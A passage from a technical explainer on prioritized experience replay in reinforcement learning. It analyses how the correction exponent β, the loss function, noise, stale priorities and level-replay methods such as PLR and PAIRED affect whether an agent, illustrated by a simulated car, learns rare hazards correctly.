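The exaggeration is not useful caution, because it depends on how rare the loss is and not on how bad it is. A loss of 10 with probability 0.001 is exaggerated by the same factor of 13. The factor rises to about 32 at a probability of 0.0001 and is only 2 at 0.1. A very rare scratched bumper would therefore be exaggerated more than a common crash.

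The car would overvalue rare windfalls in the same way. It would value a 0.001 chance of gaining 1,000 at 13 and so prefer it to a certain gain of 5, whereas a risk-averse driver would take the 5.

Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof tested almost the same gamble. Their agent could choose a safe action that always paid 2 or a risky one that paid 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1. They trained it with prioritized replay at an α of 0.6 and several fixed values of β. The balance equation, adapted to these payoffs, predicts the results well:

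| β | Value of the risky action according to the equation | Average return over training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 3.3 | 1.02 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.71 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.98 |

An agent that always played safe would average 2, and one that always gambled would average about 1. With weak correction, the agent gambled almost all the time. It began to play safe at about the point where the equation makes the two actions equal. At β = 0.4, the measured bias in the risky action's target was 2.4, compared with 2.3 from the equation. The batch normalization barely changed this measurement.

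Raising β gradually from 0.4 eventually led the agent to choose the safe action, but only after it had chosen the unsafe one for much of training. Its average return over training was 1.59, compared with 1.97 for uniform replay.

Their FrozenLake task is closer to the hazard problem. The agent crosses an icy grid where it sometimes slips sideways, earning 100 at the goal and losing 300 if it falls into a hole. Near the end of training, with β already close to 1, the agent with prioritized replay reached the goal in 62 percent of test episodes and averaged a return of 55.7. With uniform replay, the figures were 86 percent and 67.7.

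Because the penalty for moving is at most 2 per episode, these averages imply that the prioritized agent fell into a hole in about 2 percent of episodes and the uniform agent in about 6 percent. The prioritized agent therefore failed mostly by running out of time. Here the bias apparently did make the agent cautious, because the only rare extreme outcomes were losses. But nobody had chosen that amount of caution, and it reduced the average return.

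The same bias can make an agent stop trying to score. In five small Atari-like games, Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof changed the rewards during training so that each time the agent scored, it had a 2 percent chance of losing 30 points. They raised the other 98 percent of rewards slightly to keep the average the same. In Freeway, prioritized replay averaged 1.8 over training with these penalties and 49.8 without them, while uniform replay averaged 49.1 with them. Prioritized replay also fell far behind uniform replay in three of the other games. A possible reason is that, at β = 0.4, the balance equation gives a one-point reward a value of about −0.04, so scoring no longer seems worthwhile.

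### Prioritized sampling as a change of loss function

Fujimoto and colleagues describe the same bias more generally. Drawing a transition twice as often has the same average effect as drawing it at the normal rate and doubling its gradient. Any combination of priorities and loss function therefore has an equivalent loss function for uniform sampling, whose gradient for each transition is the original gradient multiplied by that transition's priority and divided by the average priority.

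If the original loss is proportional to |δ|^τ, prioritized replay is on average equivalent to uniform replay with a loss proportional to

|δ|^(τ + α − αβ)

For the usual squared error, τ is 2. With α at 0.6, the power is 2.6 at β = 0, 2.36 at β = 0.4 and 2 at β = 1. The power determines which kind of average the agent learns. A power of 2 leads to the mean, which is 1 for the bend, and a power of 1 leads to the median, which is 0. Very high powers approach the midpoint between the two most extreme outcomes, which is 500. A power of 2.6 produces the learned cost of 13.

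Many agents don't use the squared error for large mistakes. DQN agents typically use the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear beyond that. This limits the size of each update in the same way as clipping the TD error. A skid then pulls the learned cost up no more strongly than any other error above 1, apart from the effect of its priority. For the bend, whose true expected cost is 1, the results with an α of 0.6 and priorities based on unclipped errors are:

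| β | Learned cost with squared error | Learned cost with updates clipped at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 6.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 2.9 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.001 |

With clipped updates, full correction makes the car underestimate the cost by a factor of 1,000, because the weights correct for how often the skid is sampled but don't undo the clipping of its size. In a similar example from Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof, an average reward of 1 becomes 0.01 under the Huber loss. Setting β to 1 therefore gives a calibrated cost only if the mean minimizes the loss function.

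Fujimoto and colleagues propose dropping the importance weights and choosing a loss that fits the sampling. Their method, Loss-Adjusted Prioritized (LAP) experience replay, uses the Huber loss and gives each transition a priority of |δ|^α or 1, whichever is larger. Transitions with small errors are therefore sampled uniformly, with a quadratic loss. For large errors, the equivalent loss under uniform sampling has a power of 1 + α, which is at most 2 when α ≤ 1. They also tested this equivalent loss with uniform sampling and called it the Prioritized Approximation Loss (PAL).

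The first comparison added each method to TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control, on five simulated robots. On the hardest task, a humanoid, TD3 scored 6,438 without prioritization and 5,629 with prioritized experience replay. LAP raised the score to 7,856 and PAL to 8,266. LAP and PAL didn't differ meaningfully on any of the five robots, so the improvement came from the loss function rather than from replaying some transitions more often.

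On ten Atari games, the sampling itself mattered more. LAP beat prioritized experience replay on nine of them, with an average gain of 53 percent and a median gain of 25 percent, while PAL did worse than prioritized replay on six. The listed settings for prioritized replay include a β of 0.4 but no schedule. If β stayed at 0.4, prioritized replay's sampling bias was only partly corrected, which may explain some of LAP's advantage.

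These results don't make LAP a good choice for rare hazards. Fujimoto and colleagues see an advantage in learning a value between the median and the mean, since it makes learning less sensitive to outliers. But with the α of 0.4 they used for the robots, the car would learn an expected cost of about 0.016 for the bend, when the correct cost is 1. With α at 1, LAP would learn the correct cost without any weights. The same analysis shows that sampling in proportion to |δ| and making updates of equal size gives the mean with the least possible variance. LAP comes close to this at an α of 1, but the reported results use lower values.

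*Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* (Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues, 2022) identifies a problem that neither the weights nor a new loss can solve. In continuous control, a critic network predicts values and an actor network learns to choose actions from those predictions. A large TD error can mean that the critic is badly wrong about a transition, so the actor may learn the wrong lesson from it. Their method therefore trains the actor on transitions with small errors, and trains both networks on some uniformly sampled transitions. For a new skid, the critic would learn about the danger first and the actor would concentrate on it only later.

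### Experiments with and without the weights

Schaul and colleagues compared no correction with full correction on a few Atari games, using the rank-based variant. Full correction slowed learning at first but reduced the risk of settling too early on a poor policy, and sometimes gave better final results. Full correction also did better on average than uniform replay. The uncorrected version used a quarter of the usual learning rate, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of β.

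*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* lowers the priority of old experience and optionally adds importance weights with β at 0.4. On a text version of FrozenLake, the weights raised the best success rate only from 26.6 to 28.1 percent, but the version with weights was the only one that ended training at its best level. This result comes from a single task, and the priorities are based on the size of the reward instead of the TD error.

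*DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) found no such benefit in a small test. On CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, prioritized replay was no more accurate than uniform replay at any β, and at β = 0.9999 it ended about 100 points lower. This result is weak evidence about hazards because CartPole is predictable and has no rare outcomes that need correcting.

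Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof offer the most direct evidence, because they varied α and β separately and repeated each setting ten times. In their gambling task and a longer version of it, full correction (β = 1) raised prioritized replay to about the level of the alternative they propose. On FrozenLake with α at 0.6, raising β from 0 to 1 improved the average return over training from −13.3 to 2.8. With α at 1, the return was −4.2 even with full correction. More aggressive sampling can therefore still hurt performance after the weights have removed its bias from the average update.

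An alternative called SAMPLE uses the priorities only to choose a state and action, then trains on a random stored transition with that same state and action. The car would still practice the dangerous bend more often, but skids would make up the same share of its training samples there as they do in the buffer. This avoids exaggerating how likely a skid is, even when β is below 1, but it replays the skid less often. It also needs several stored visits to the same state, or a reliable way to group similar states.

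Current methods differ in whether they use importance weights. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) still presents the weights as a standard part of the method. In *VLM-Guided Experience Replay*, the prioritized baseline raises β from 0.4 to 1, but two other replay methods in the same comparison use no importance weights.

*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses prioritized replay to train a driving agent whose risk cost is usually near zero and occasionally very high. Uniform replay sampled too few of the high values. The priority combines the prediction errors for reward and risk, and β rises toward 1 so that the updates eventually become unbiased. Prioritized sampling can help the agent learn its risk estimates sooner, but any lasting caution has to come from how it uses them.

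### Choosing β for rare hazards

If the car needs an accurate estimate of expected cost, β should reach 1, the value loss should be the squared error, and the buffer should contain hazards at the intended rate. The program should not clip rewards or TD errors, although training may then need a lower learning rate to stay stable.

Starting β below 1 can speed up early learning because the correction is weaker. But an exaggerated value can change which action the agent prefers, and therefore which experience it collects, as the gambling task shows. If a wrong preference could be harmful, β can be 1 from the beginning. A smaller α also limits the bias, but it reduces exposure to hazards.

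A designer who wants the car to be more careful than the average cost requires should build that caution into the objective. One option is to multiply the penalty for a skid. A factor of 6 raises the bend's expected cost from 1 to 6, and the factor stays the same if skids become rarer. The designer could also minimize the average cost of the worst 1 percent of passes, which is 100 for this bend, or limit the probability of a skid. Other people can inspect and challenge any of these choices. The caution that comes from leaving β at 0.4, however, depends on α, the rarity of the event and the loss function, and it disappears if someone completes the annealing schedule.

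Training can also unintentionally stop before β reaches 1. If a run planned for a million updates stops after 500,000, β has reached only 0.7, and the car's learned cost for the bend may still be almost three times too high. Choosing the best-scoring version from anywhere in training can also leave the correction incomplete. Schaul and colleagues selected their Atari agents this way for the final evaluation, so some may have been saved while the correction was still partial. For a safety-critical agent, each saved version's record should include β, and any version saved before β reached 1 needs further training at full correction before anyone relies on its cost estimates.

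## Separating hazards from noise and outdated errors

Even with full importance-sampling correction, the priorities still determine what fills each batch. Danger is only one possible reason for a bad prediction. The outcome may also be random, the network may be too small to fit it, or the stored error may come from a much older version of the network.

### Errors that replay cannot reduce

Suppose the simulator rewards the car for a smooth ride, and on harmless gravel this reward varies randomly around its average. Even after the network has learned the average, each gravel transition has a TD error equal to the gap between its own reward and the average. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the mean size of that gap is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ, and more training doesn't reduce it. The reward in a stored transition never changes, so prioritized replay keeps sampling the roughest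 and smoothest moments in the buffer.

A hazard that the car can see coming, by contrast, loses its priority as the network learns to predict it.

In the ten-hazard buffer, suppose that 1,000 of the ordinary transitions are on gravel with σ at 5. With α at 0.6, the samples are divided as follows:

| Transitions | Share of buffer | Share of samples, hazards new | Share of samples, hazards learned |
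|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.06% |
| Gravel | 10% | 48% | 48% |
| Other | 89.9% | 51% | 52% |

Gravel takes up almost half of every batch throughout training. Once the hazards' error has fallen to 0.1, the program draws them 0.57 times as often as uniform replay would, so the car gets less practice on ice than it would without prioritization.

*Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (Sujit, Nath and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this problem with an agent that crosses an empty 7 × 7 grid to reach a reward of 2 in the opposite corner. One state near the center gives a random reward between −0.5 and 0.5. This reward averages 0, so the agent has nothing useful to learn there, but the mean error never falls below 0.25. Prioritized replay sampled this state very often and failed to solve the task with limited experience, while uniform replay did better.

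Limited network capacity also leaves lasting errors. If a small network can't distinguish an icy bend from a dry one, it predicts a value between the two and is wrong about both. More replay only shifts that value, but a larger network could learn the difference.

Extra replay can make predictions worse elsewhere. Panahi and colleagues trained a small network on their 50-state chain using prioritized replay with α at 1 and no importance weights. The overall error rose early in training before it fell. They suspect that the program oversampled the rewarded last step, which also raised the network's values for nearby states, and that the resulting errors led to still more replay. Computing the targets from a copy of the network that was updated only every 500 steps reduced the spike but left prioritized replay with little advantage over uniform replay.

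### Taking the noise out of the priority

Panahi and colleagues propose averaging out the noise by training a second predictor to estimate the expected TD error for each state and action, then using the size of that estimate as the priority. On gravel, the positive and negative errors cancel, so the priority approaches zero. This worked better than the bare version of prioritized replay on a chain with a noisy final reward. Standard prioritized replay was even more robust, probably because of its importance weights and some uniform sampling. The new priority performed poorly when the agent also had to choose its actions on the chain.

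*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (UPER) instead separates epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which it can't. The priority is

p = ½ log(1 + E/A)

where E is the epistemic part and A is the aleatoric part. The formula comes from a simple estimation problem. Suppose someone's uncertainty about a mean has variance E, and each observation has noise with variance A. After one observation, the uncertainty about the mean shrinks to EA/(E + A), and ½ log(1 + E/A) is the information gained. With E at 4, an observation is worth 0.80 if A is 1 but only 0.02 if A is 100.

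UPER trains an ensemble of ten predictors that each estimate the whole distribution of returns. It computes A as the variance of their averaged distribution, and E as their disagreement plus the squared gap between their average prediction and the sampled target.

In the first test, an agent had five choices with the same average reward of 2 but standard deviations from 0.1 to 2.1. Even once an agent knows the averages, its mean absolute error is 21 times larger for the noisiest choice than for the least noisy. With priorities based on TD error, the agent oversampled the noisy choices and learned the averages less accurately. With UPER, it did about as well as with an ideal priority based on the distance between each estimate and the choice's true average.

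In a grid with noisy rewards near the start and a large, reliable reward at the end, ordinary prioritized replay still learned faster than uniform replay, so noise doesn't always cancel the benefit of prioritization. UPER learned faster than both. On 57 Atari games, with only three runs per game, UPER had a higher median score than an ensemble that differed only in using TD error as its priority. The ensemble took about 12 percent more time per iteration on a GPU and 60 percent more on a CPU.

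But a random outcome can still be dangerous. At the bend with invisible ice, where one pass in 1,000 brings a penalty of 1,000, the expected TD error is zero once the network has learned the average penalty. Panahi and colleagues' priority would then be as low for the bend as for gravel.

UPER's formula would still give the skid a higher priority, because it uses the gap between the prediction and the sampled outcome instead of the true mean. The cost has a variance of about 999, and the skid is 999 away from the prediction, so its priority is ½ log(1 + 999²/999) ≈ 3.5. A gravel reward one standard deviation from its average has a priority of 0.35, whatever σ is. The skid's priority depends on its rarity and not its severity, so an equally rare scratched bumper with a cost of 10 would also have a priority of 3.5.

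These figures assume that the predictors have learned to account for the skid. UPER represents returns by evenly spaced quantiles. With 200 quantiles, for example, the lowest is at 0.25 percent, so an outcome with a probability of 0.1 percent is too rare for any of them to capture. Under fully corrected sampling, the predictors would therefore learn a cost of 0 for the bend.

Sujit and colleagues use a measure called reducible loss, which takes less computation. Many agents already keep a target network, an older copy of the value network, to compute stable targets. The priority is the current network's loss on a transition minus the target network's loss, with negative values set to zero and a small constant added. On gravel, both networks make the same unavoidable error, so the priority is close to zero.

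Reducible loss, the current network's squared error minus an older copy's, is close to zero for a new skid because both networks are equally wrong about it. After one update, the current network is slightly less wrong than the older copy, so the difference becomes negative and the priority drops to its minimum. The method mainly favors transitions that the network is forgetting. If a skid's true value is −1,000, and the older copy predicts −950 while the current network predicts −800, the reducible loss is 200² − 50² = 37,500. This could protect a hazard that the car has already learned, but a new hazard would need to be prioritized in some other way.

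Prioritizing by reducible loss beat both uniform and ordinary prioritized replay on six of nine simulated control tasks. It also solved the grid with the random reward more reliably than ordinary prioritized replay. The control-task results don't show whether the gain came from ignoring noise or from replaying forgotten transitions.

### Priorities from an older network

With a million stored transitions and batches of 32, the program draws each transition and recomputes its priority about once every 31,000 updates on average, so a typical priority is about that many updates old. If a priority is too high, the program will soon draw the transition and correct it. A priority that is too low can go uncorrected for much longer. Suppose the car learns about ice and then forgets it. Its stored skids still have the low priorities they were given before it forgot, and at the reduced rate in the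 gravel example, the program would take another 55,000 updates on average to draw each one.

Pan, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay*, argue that outdated priorities remove much of the method's benefit. With α at 1 and no importance weights, prioritized sampling turns the squared loss into a cubic one, which they prove reduces large errors faster. If 1,000 examples all start with an error of 2, the cubic loss is ahead until the errors reach about 0.57, after which the squared loss is ahead.

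This example doesn't show that prioritization helps, though, because prioritized sampling is the same as uniform sampling when all errors are equal. The two losses match only after dividing the cubic gradient by the average error, and that division removes the cubic loss's larger steps. Prioritization can help only when the errors differ and the stored priorities reflect those differences.

Pan and colleagues trained a small network to fit a curve that oscillates quickly on one side and slowly on the other. Updating every priority after each batch worked significantly better than updating only the priorities in that batch, and the batch-only method did worse than uniform sampling. With only 400 training examples, the advantage of full updates over uniform sampling shrank considerably, because the examples covered the curve too thinly. Full updates also helped a DQN agent on mountain car.

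Panahi and colleagues found no benefit from refreshing priorities every 10 or 1,000 steps when they used neural networks on their chain. On mountain car, refreshing combined with a rule against drawing the same transition twice in a batch did no better than uniform replay. Network size may explain part of the disagreement with Pan and colleagues, who used only 16 units per layer so that each update would disturb the values of many other states. Panahi and colleagues used 64 on mountain car. Refreshing doesn't help in every case, but it is worth testing on a particular agent.

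Refreshing outdated errors also can't add states that the buffer lacks. Pan and colleagues' method uses a model of the environment to search for states with large errors, including states the agent has never visited. It repeatedly shifts a state in the direction that increases its error, adding some random noise. The method beat ordinary prioritized replay on four small tasks. For the car, such a search could find an unvisited icy bend only if the model already included ice.

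### Discounting old experience in language models

A language model's policy can change substantially after a few updates, so old experience may no longer suit it. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* multiplies each trajectory's priority by a discount for age:

p = base priority × exp(−age/T)

Age is the number of training steps since the program collected the trajectory. In the experiments, the base priority is the size of the reward, and the decay constant T is usually 500. At that value, a trajectory loses half its priority in about 350 steps.

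The exponential form has a statistical motivation. Importance weights can correct for the difference between the old and current policies, but the number of useful samples falls at least exponentially with a measure of the divergence between them. The method assumes that this divergence grows steadily with training.

The best scores during training were:

| Task | No replay | Prioritized, no age discount | Prioritized, with age discount |
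|---|---|---|---|
| Box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban, simple version) | 0.49 | −0.91 | 2.30 |
| Answering questions with a search engine | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| FrozenLake, shown as images | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

The discount clearly made this form of replay work. However, the experiments don't include uniform replay or replay that favors recent trajectories without using the reward, so much of the gain could come from recency alone. The results also depend heavily on the decay constant, T. On the puzzle, the best score fell to 1.50 with T at 1,000 and to −0.90 with T at 1,500. Replay added almost nothing on two easy tasks, where the model soon reached the best possible score or started near it.

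Freshness discounting can be especially harmful for rare hazards. If a serious failure occurs once every 5,000 steps and T is 500, its priority falls to about 0.00005 (e⁻¹⁰) of its original value before the next one occurs. The program also deletes the lowest-priority entries first when the buffer is full. Under the base priority, a large penalty counts as much as a large reward and keeps counting after the model has learned it, but failures get almost no priority on tasks that give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

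### Comparisons with uniform replay

In an early version of the original paper, Schaul and colleagues reported that prioritized replay beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games. Results on other tasks are less favorable. Panahi and colleagues ran each method 100 times per task and found no improvement in learning speed on mountain car, two other classic control tasks or a grid with a cliff. Pan and colleagues found that uniform replay did better on two simulated walking robots. Sujit and colleagues found that prioritization hurt performance on three simulated robots and on two of five small Atari-like games.

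The cliff grid most closely resembles the hazard problem of these, because falls are rare and carry a large penalty. The average learning curves were similar, but individual runs with uniform replay sometimes collapsed, even late in training. This happened less with ordinary prioritized replay, and the versions based on expected TD error appeared the most stable. Averaging over runs can therefore hide a safety benefit, although the effect here was visible only in plots of individual runs.

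The largest failure is less informative because its cause is unclear. Rajakrishnan, Desell and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning*, added prioritized replay to an existing agent, and its average return on the pole-balancing task fell from 261 to 19. On mountain car, it scored −200 in every trial. They blame transitions with large errors that the agent couldn't learn. But both tasks have predictable dynamics, so random outcomes are an unlikely cause, and the agent may have learned almost nothing because its settings were unsuitable.

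Prioritization did much better in *Experience Constrained Hierarchical Federated Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale UAV Teams* (Huang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026). Simulated drones had to inspect a chemical leak or intercept a wildfire, and danger limited how much experience they could collect. Prioritized replay raised the success rate by 8 to 15 percent on the chemical task and multiplied it by two to five on the wildfire task, where successful interceptions were rare and uniform replay often failed to sample them. As in Blind Cliffwalk, the method helped find rare successes, so this is weaker evidence that it would help with rare disasters.

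### Putting danger into the priority

If a designer can measure danger, the priority can include it directly. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, do this for an urban-driving agent. One network predicts future reward and another predicts future cost, so each transition has a reward TD error δ_r and a cost TD error δ_c. The priority is

p = ω_r|δ_r| + ω_c|δ_c|

To set the two weights, the program divides the reward error by the cost error and limits the ratio ρ to between 0.2 and 5. It then sets ω_r to ρ/(1 + ρ) and ω_c to 1/(1 + ρ).

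If the cost error is 10 and the reward error is 1, the limited ratio is 0.2 and the priority is about 8.5. Swapping the two errors gives the same priority, because the rule gives more weight to whichever error is larger and doesn't favor cost errors over reward errors. Its advantage is that a surprising risk can raise the priority even when the reward was easy to predict.

For each nearby road user, the program calculates risk by multiplying the estimated probability of a collision by a harm score based on the speeds, masses and angle of impact. In the "ethical" mode, the cost combines the average risk, how unequally the risk is spread across people, and the worst possible harm. In the "selfish" mode, the cost includes only the risk to the car.

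Li and Okhrin trained the agent on 1,300 recorded traffic scenes and tested it on 75 others. They repeated the training with three limits on total cost. The average risk to other road users was:

| Cost limit | Ethical, with prioritization | Ethical, without | Selfish, with prioritization | Selfish, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.165 | 0.099 | 0.154 |
| 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.139 | 0.157 | 0.128 |
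| 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.134 | 0.119 | 0.176 |

Prioritization lowered the risk in the ethical mode by 26 to 57 percent. In the selfish mode, it raised the risk at the middle limit. The risk varied widely, and the lowest average, 0.071, had a reported spread of 0.074.

The two agents differ only in whether they use prioritization, so this comparison shows the effect of prioritization as a whole. Isolating the effect of the cost term would require a third agent with ordinary prioritized replay based only on the reward error, which Li and Okhrin did not test.

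The cost term is also a prediction error, so a dangerous maneuver loses priority once the agent can predict its cost. A designer who wants the agent to keep practicing the maneuver could base part of the priority on the cost itself. In the gravel example, a minimum priority of 10 for each hazard would keep hazards at 0.9 percent of the samples after the car has learned them, instead of 0.06 percent.

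Both approaches require someone to define the cost in advance, and any hazard left out of the definition has a cost of zero. For example, if the definition covers collisions but not skids that end safely, the car gets no extra practice on those near misses. TD error doesn't depend on such a definition, so a sensible priority can include both a general error term and the cost term.

A rule designed for ordinary performance can also implicitly exclude hazards. Rajakrishnan and colleagues store a second copy of a transition if the agent is uncertain about it and its reward is positive. They report that their agent outperformed two other uncertainty-aware agents on four of five small Atari-like games. But their agent would never copy a skid with a reward of −1,000, and every copy of another transition reduces the skid's share of the buffer. Importance weights can't correct this, because the copies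 are part of the buffer.

### Signs to watch in a training log

The average TD error in training batches is a poor measure of an agent's overall error, because prioritized replay deliberately selects large errors. For a fairer comparison, Sujit and colleagues ran their trained agents for 10,000 more steps and measured the TD errors on this fresh experience. On a four-legged running task, the mean was 0.62 after uniform replay, 2.24 after replay prioritized by TD error and 0.35 after replay prioritized by reducible loss. Even this average is little help in judging errors on hazards that are too rare to appear in 10,000 steps.

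A more useful log counts how often the program replays each transition and groups the most frequent ones by situation. If gravel dominates the list, the priorities reflect noise. The log should also show how often the same transition appears more than once in a batch. If α is 1, one skid with an error of 1,000 among 10,000 transitions with errors of 0.1 would take up about half of every batch.

Huang and colleagues offer two measures for this purpose, both of which require someone to first label the transitions that matter for the task. The first is the labeled transitions' share of the high-error replays minus their share of the buffer. The second is their share of the total error in those replays. The first measure's correlation with the final success rate was 0.70 on the wildfire task and 0.37 on the chemical task. The labels there often marked successes, so a safety reviewer would need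 to label hazards separately.

The log should also record each transition's signed error every time the program replays it. The pattern suggests a cause:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Error shrinks with replay | The network is learning | Whether hazards still get enough practice afterward |
| Errors stay large but average to zero in similar states | Random outcomes | How severe the worst outcomes are |
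| Errors stay large and keep the same sign | Limited capacity or changing targets | Whether a larger network or slower target updates help |
| A new measurement is far above the stored priority | Outdated priority | Whether the network has forgotten other hazards |

A situation can be dangerous even if its errors average near zero, as they do at the bend with invisible ice. A large network may also memorize individual noisy rewards, which would shrink its errors on stored transitions, so its errors also need to be measured on new drives.

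The program can find outdated priorities by storing the update number at which it last computed each one. It can then occasionally recompute a random thousand priorities, which takes about as many predictions as 31 ordinary batches. A random thousand from a buffer of a million would probably miss all ten known hazards, so the program should also recompute those ten every time, which it can do in a single batch.

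## Replaying or generating whole environments

A stored skid always replays with the same slide and the same penalty, even if the car's current policy would have braked earlier. Instead of recorded drives, level methods store a score and an identifier for each level, which here is a road. The identifier can be the random seed that produced the level. To replay it, the simulator rebuilds the road, and the car drives it again from the start with its current policy.

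A fresh drive lets the car try a different response to the ice, but it takes much more computation than an update from a stored transition, because the car must drive a whole road to practice one bend. The car is sure to meet the ice again only if the seed fixes the ice's position. If the seed fixes only the shape of the road, and ice forms by chance on one drive in 1,000, a replay is no more likely to be icy than any other drive. A designer who wants level replay to repeat a hazard must therefore make the hazard part of the level.

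The main level-replay experiments train agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that discards its episodes after a few updates. These agents store no old transitions to prioritize, so choosing levels is the main way to control what they practice.

### How prioritized level replay chooses a level

*Prioritized Level Replay* (PLR) treats the level generator as a black box. The simulator only has to identify each level and be able to return to it. For every episode, the program takes these steps:

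1. It decides at random whether to play a new level or replay an old one. With a fixed training set, the probability of a replay is the share of levels the agent has already seen, so after 150 of 200 levels it replays three times in four.
2. If it chose a new level, it draws one uniformly from those the agent has not seen. If it chose a replay, it draws one according to the levels' scores and ages.
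3. The agent plays the level and trains on the episode.
4. The program computes a new score from the episode's TD errors and records when the agent last played the level.

The usual score is the average size of the agent's value errors over the episode. These errors are small on levels that are very easy or far beyond the agent's ability, because it correctly predicts the outcome. They should be largest on levels where the agent sometimes succeeds, so the program should move to harder levels as the agent improves. An icy road where the car always crashes therefore gets a low score if the agent predicts the crash.

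The program then ranks the levels from highest to lowest score and draws level i with probability

P_score(i) = (1/rank_i)^(1/temperature) / Σ_k (1/rank_k)^(1/temperature)

This is the same formula as rank-based prioritized experience replay, with 1/temperature in place of α. The PLR paper writes the temperature as β, but it is unrelated to the correction exponent β in prioritized experience replay. Schaul and colleagues' α of 0.7 corresponds to a temperature of about 1.4. The PLR experiments used a temperature of 0.1, chosen through a search, which corresponds to an α of 10.

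With four levels at a temperature of 1, the terms are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. They add up to 25/12, so the top level gets 12/25, or 48 percent. At 0.1, each term is raised to the tenth power, and the second level's term falls from 1/2 to 1/1,024:

| Rank | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.1, with 10% chosen by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 88% | 99.9% | 90% |
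| 2 | 24% | 8.7% | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.002% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 12% | 0.9% | 0.0001% | 3.3% |

At a temperature of 0.1, an icy road ranked second gets about one in a thousand score-based replays, and one ranked fourth gets about one in a million. As in rank-based experience replay, only the order of the scores matters.

The last column adds staleness-based sampling. A score goes out of date as the policy changes, so the program chooses some replays by age:

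P_replay = (1 − s) · P_score + s · P_age

Here s is the staleness share, and P_age is proportional to the number of episodes since the agent last played the level. The experiments used s = 0.1 for one set of games and s = 0.3 for another. In the table, nearly all the practice on the three lower levels comes from the staleness term.

Staleness sampling helps less when there are many levels. With 200 levels, uniform sampling would give each one 0.5 percent of the episodes. With a temperature of 0.1 and an s of 0.1, the top level gets about 90 percent of replays, the second gets about a quarter of its uniform share, and each lower level gets about a tenth. PLR therefore gives the car less practice on the icy road than uniform sampling would, unless that level ranks first. The ranks change during training, because a level's score falls as the agent learns it and another level takes its place.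 Over a whole run, the amount of practice the agent gets on a hazard depends mostly on how long that hazard's level ranks first.

PLR has no importance weights. An episode from the top-ranked level counts as much in training as an episode from any other level, so the agent learns as if that level were as common as it is in replay. Staleness sampling keeps the scores up to date and gives every stored level some practice, but it doesn't make situations as frequent in training as they are in the generator or on real roads.

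If the generator can produce unlimited levels, the program stores only a fixed number. After the agent plays a new level, the program replaces the stored level with the lowest replay probability if the new level has a higher score. A road that the car has learned to drive safely is a likely candidate for deletion. If one generated road in 10,000 is icy and half of all episodes use new roads, the next icy one will appear after about 20,000 episodes on average.

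### PLR on games and mazes

The main test of PLR was the Procgen Benchmark, a set of 16 simple video games with randomly generated levels. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played levels they had never seen. Compared with uniform sampling, PLR significantly improved the test return in 10 of the 16 games and raised the average by 28 percent. Combining PLR with UCB-DrAC, a method that alters the training images so that the agent learns to ignore irrelevant details, raised the average by 76 percent over standard PPO. In a harder version with 500 training levels, the gains were 35 percent for PLR alone and 83 percent for the combination.

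Two games account for about two-thirds of the 76 percent average improvement. The combined method multiplied the return by six in Dodgeball and nearly quadrupled it in BigFish. The median improvement was about 21 percent.

On a set of mazes with locked doors and hidden keys, PLR with 6,000 training levels beat uniform sampling from all 4 billion or so possible levels. In one run, it took about 4,000 updates to find a useful order of difficulty, then gradually moved to harder mazes.

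These tests measured average return on new levels from the same generator, so they don't show how agents handle the rarest or most harmful levels. The Procgen results are still a warning for anyone who wants to focus on hazards, because choosing replays by score alone was considerably worse than uniform sampling. Choosing them by age alone was also considerably worse, and PLR helped only when it used both score and age.

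### Building levels with PAIRED

PLR can replay an icy road only after its generator happens to produce one, but a generator could be trained to produce one. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), which trains three networks together. The protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to train. The antagonist is a second agent that plays the same levels. The generator builds the levels, for example by placing walls in a maze one at a time.

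After both agents have played a level several times, the program estimates the protagonist's regret by subtracting the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return. The generator and the antagonist train to increase this estimate, and the protagonist trains to reduce it.

For the car, the payoffs might look like this:

| Road | Protagonist's return | Antagonist's return | Generator's payoff |
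|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Icy bend that is safe at low speed | −1,000 | 15 | 1,015 |
| Ice that no driver can cross | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 |

A generator trained only to minimize the protagonist's return would get the same reward from either icy road. In mazes, such generators tend to put the goal where no agent can reach it, so the protagonist learns nothing. PAIRED gives the generator no reward for an impossible level because the antagonist fails too.

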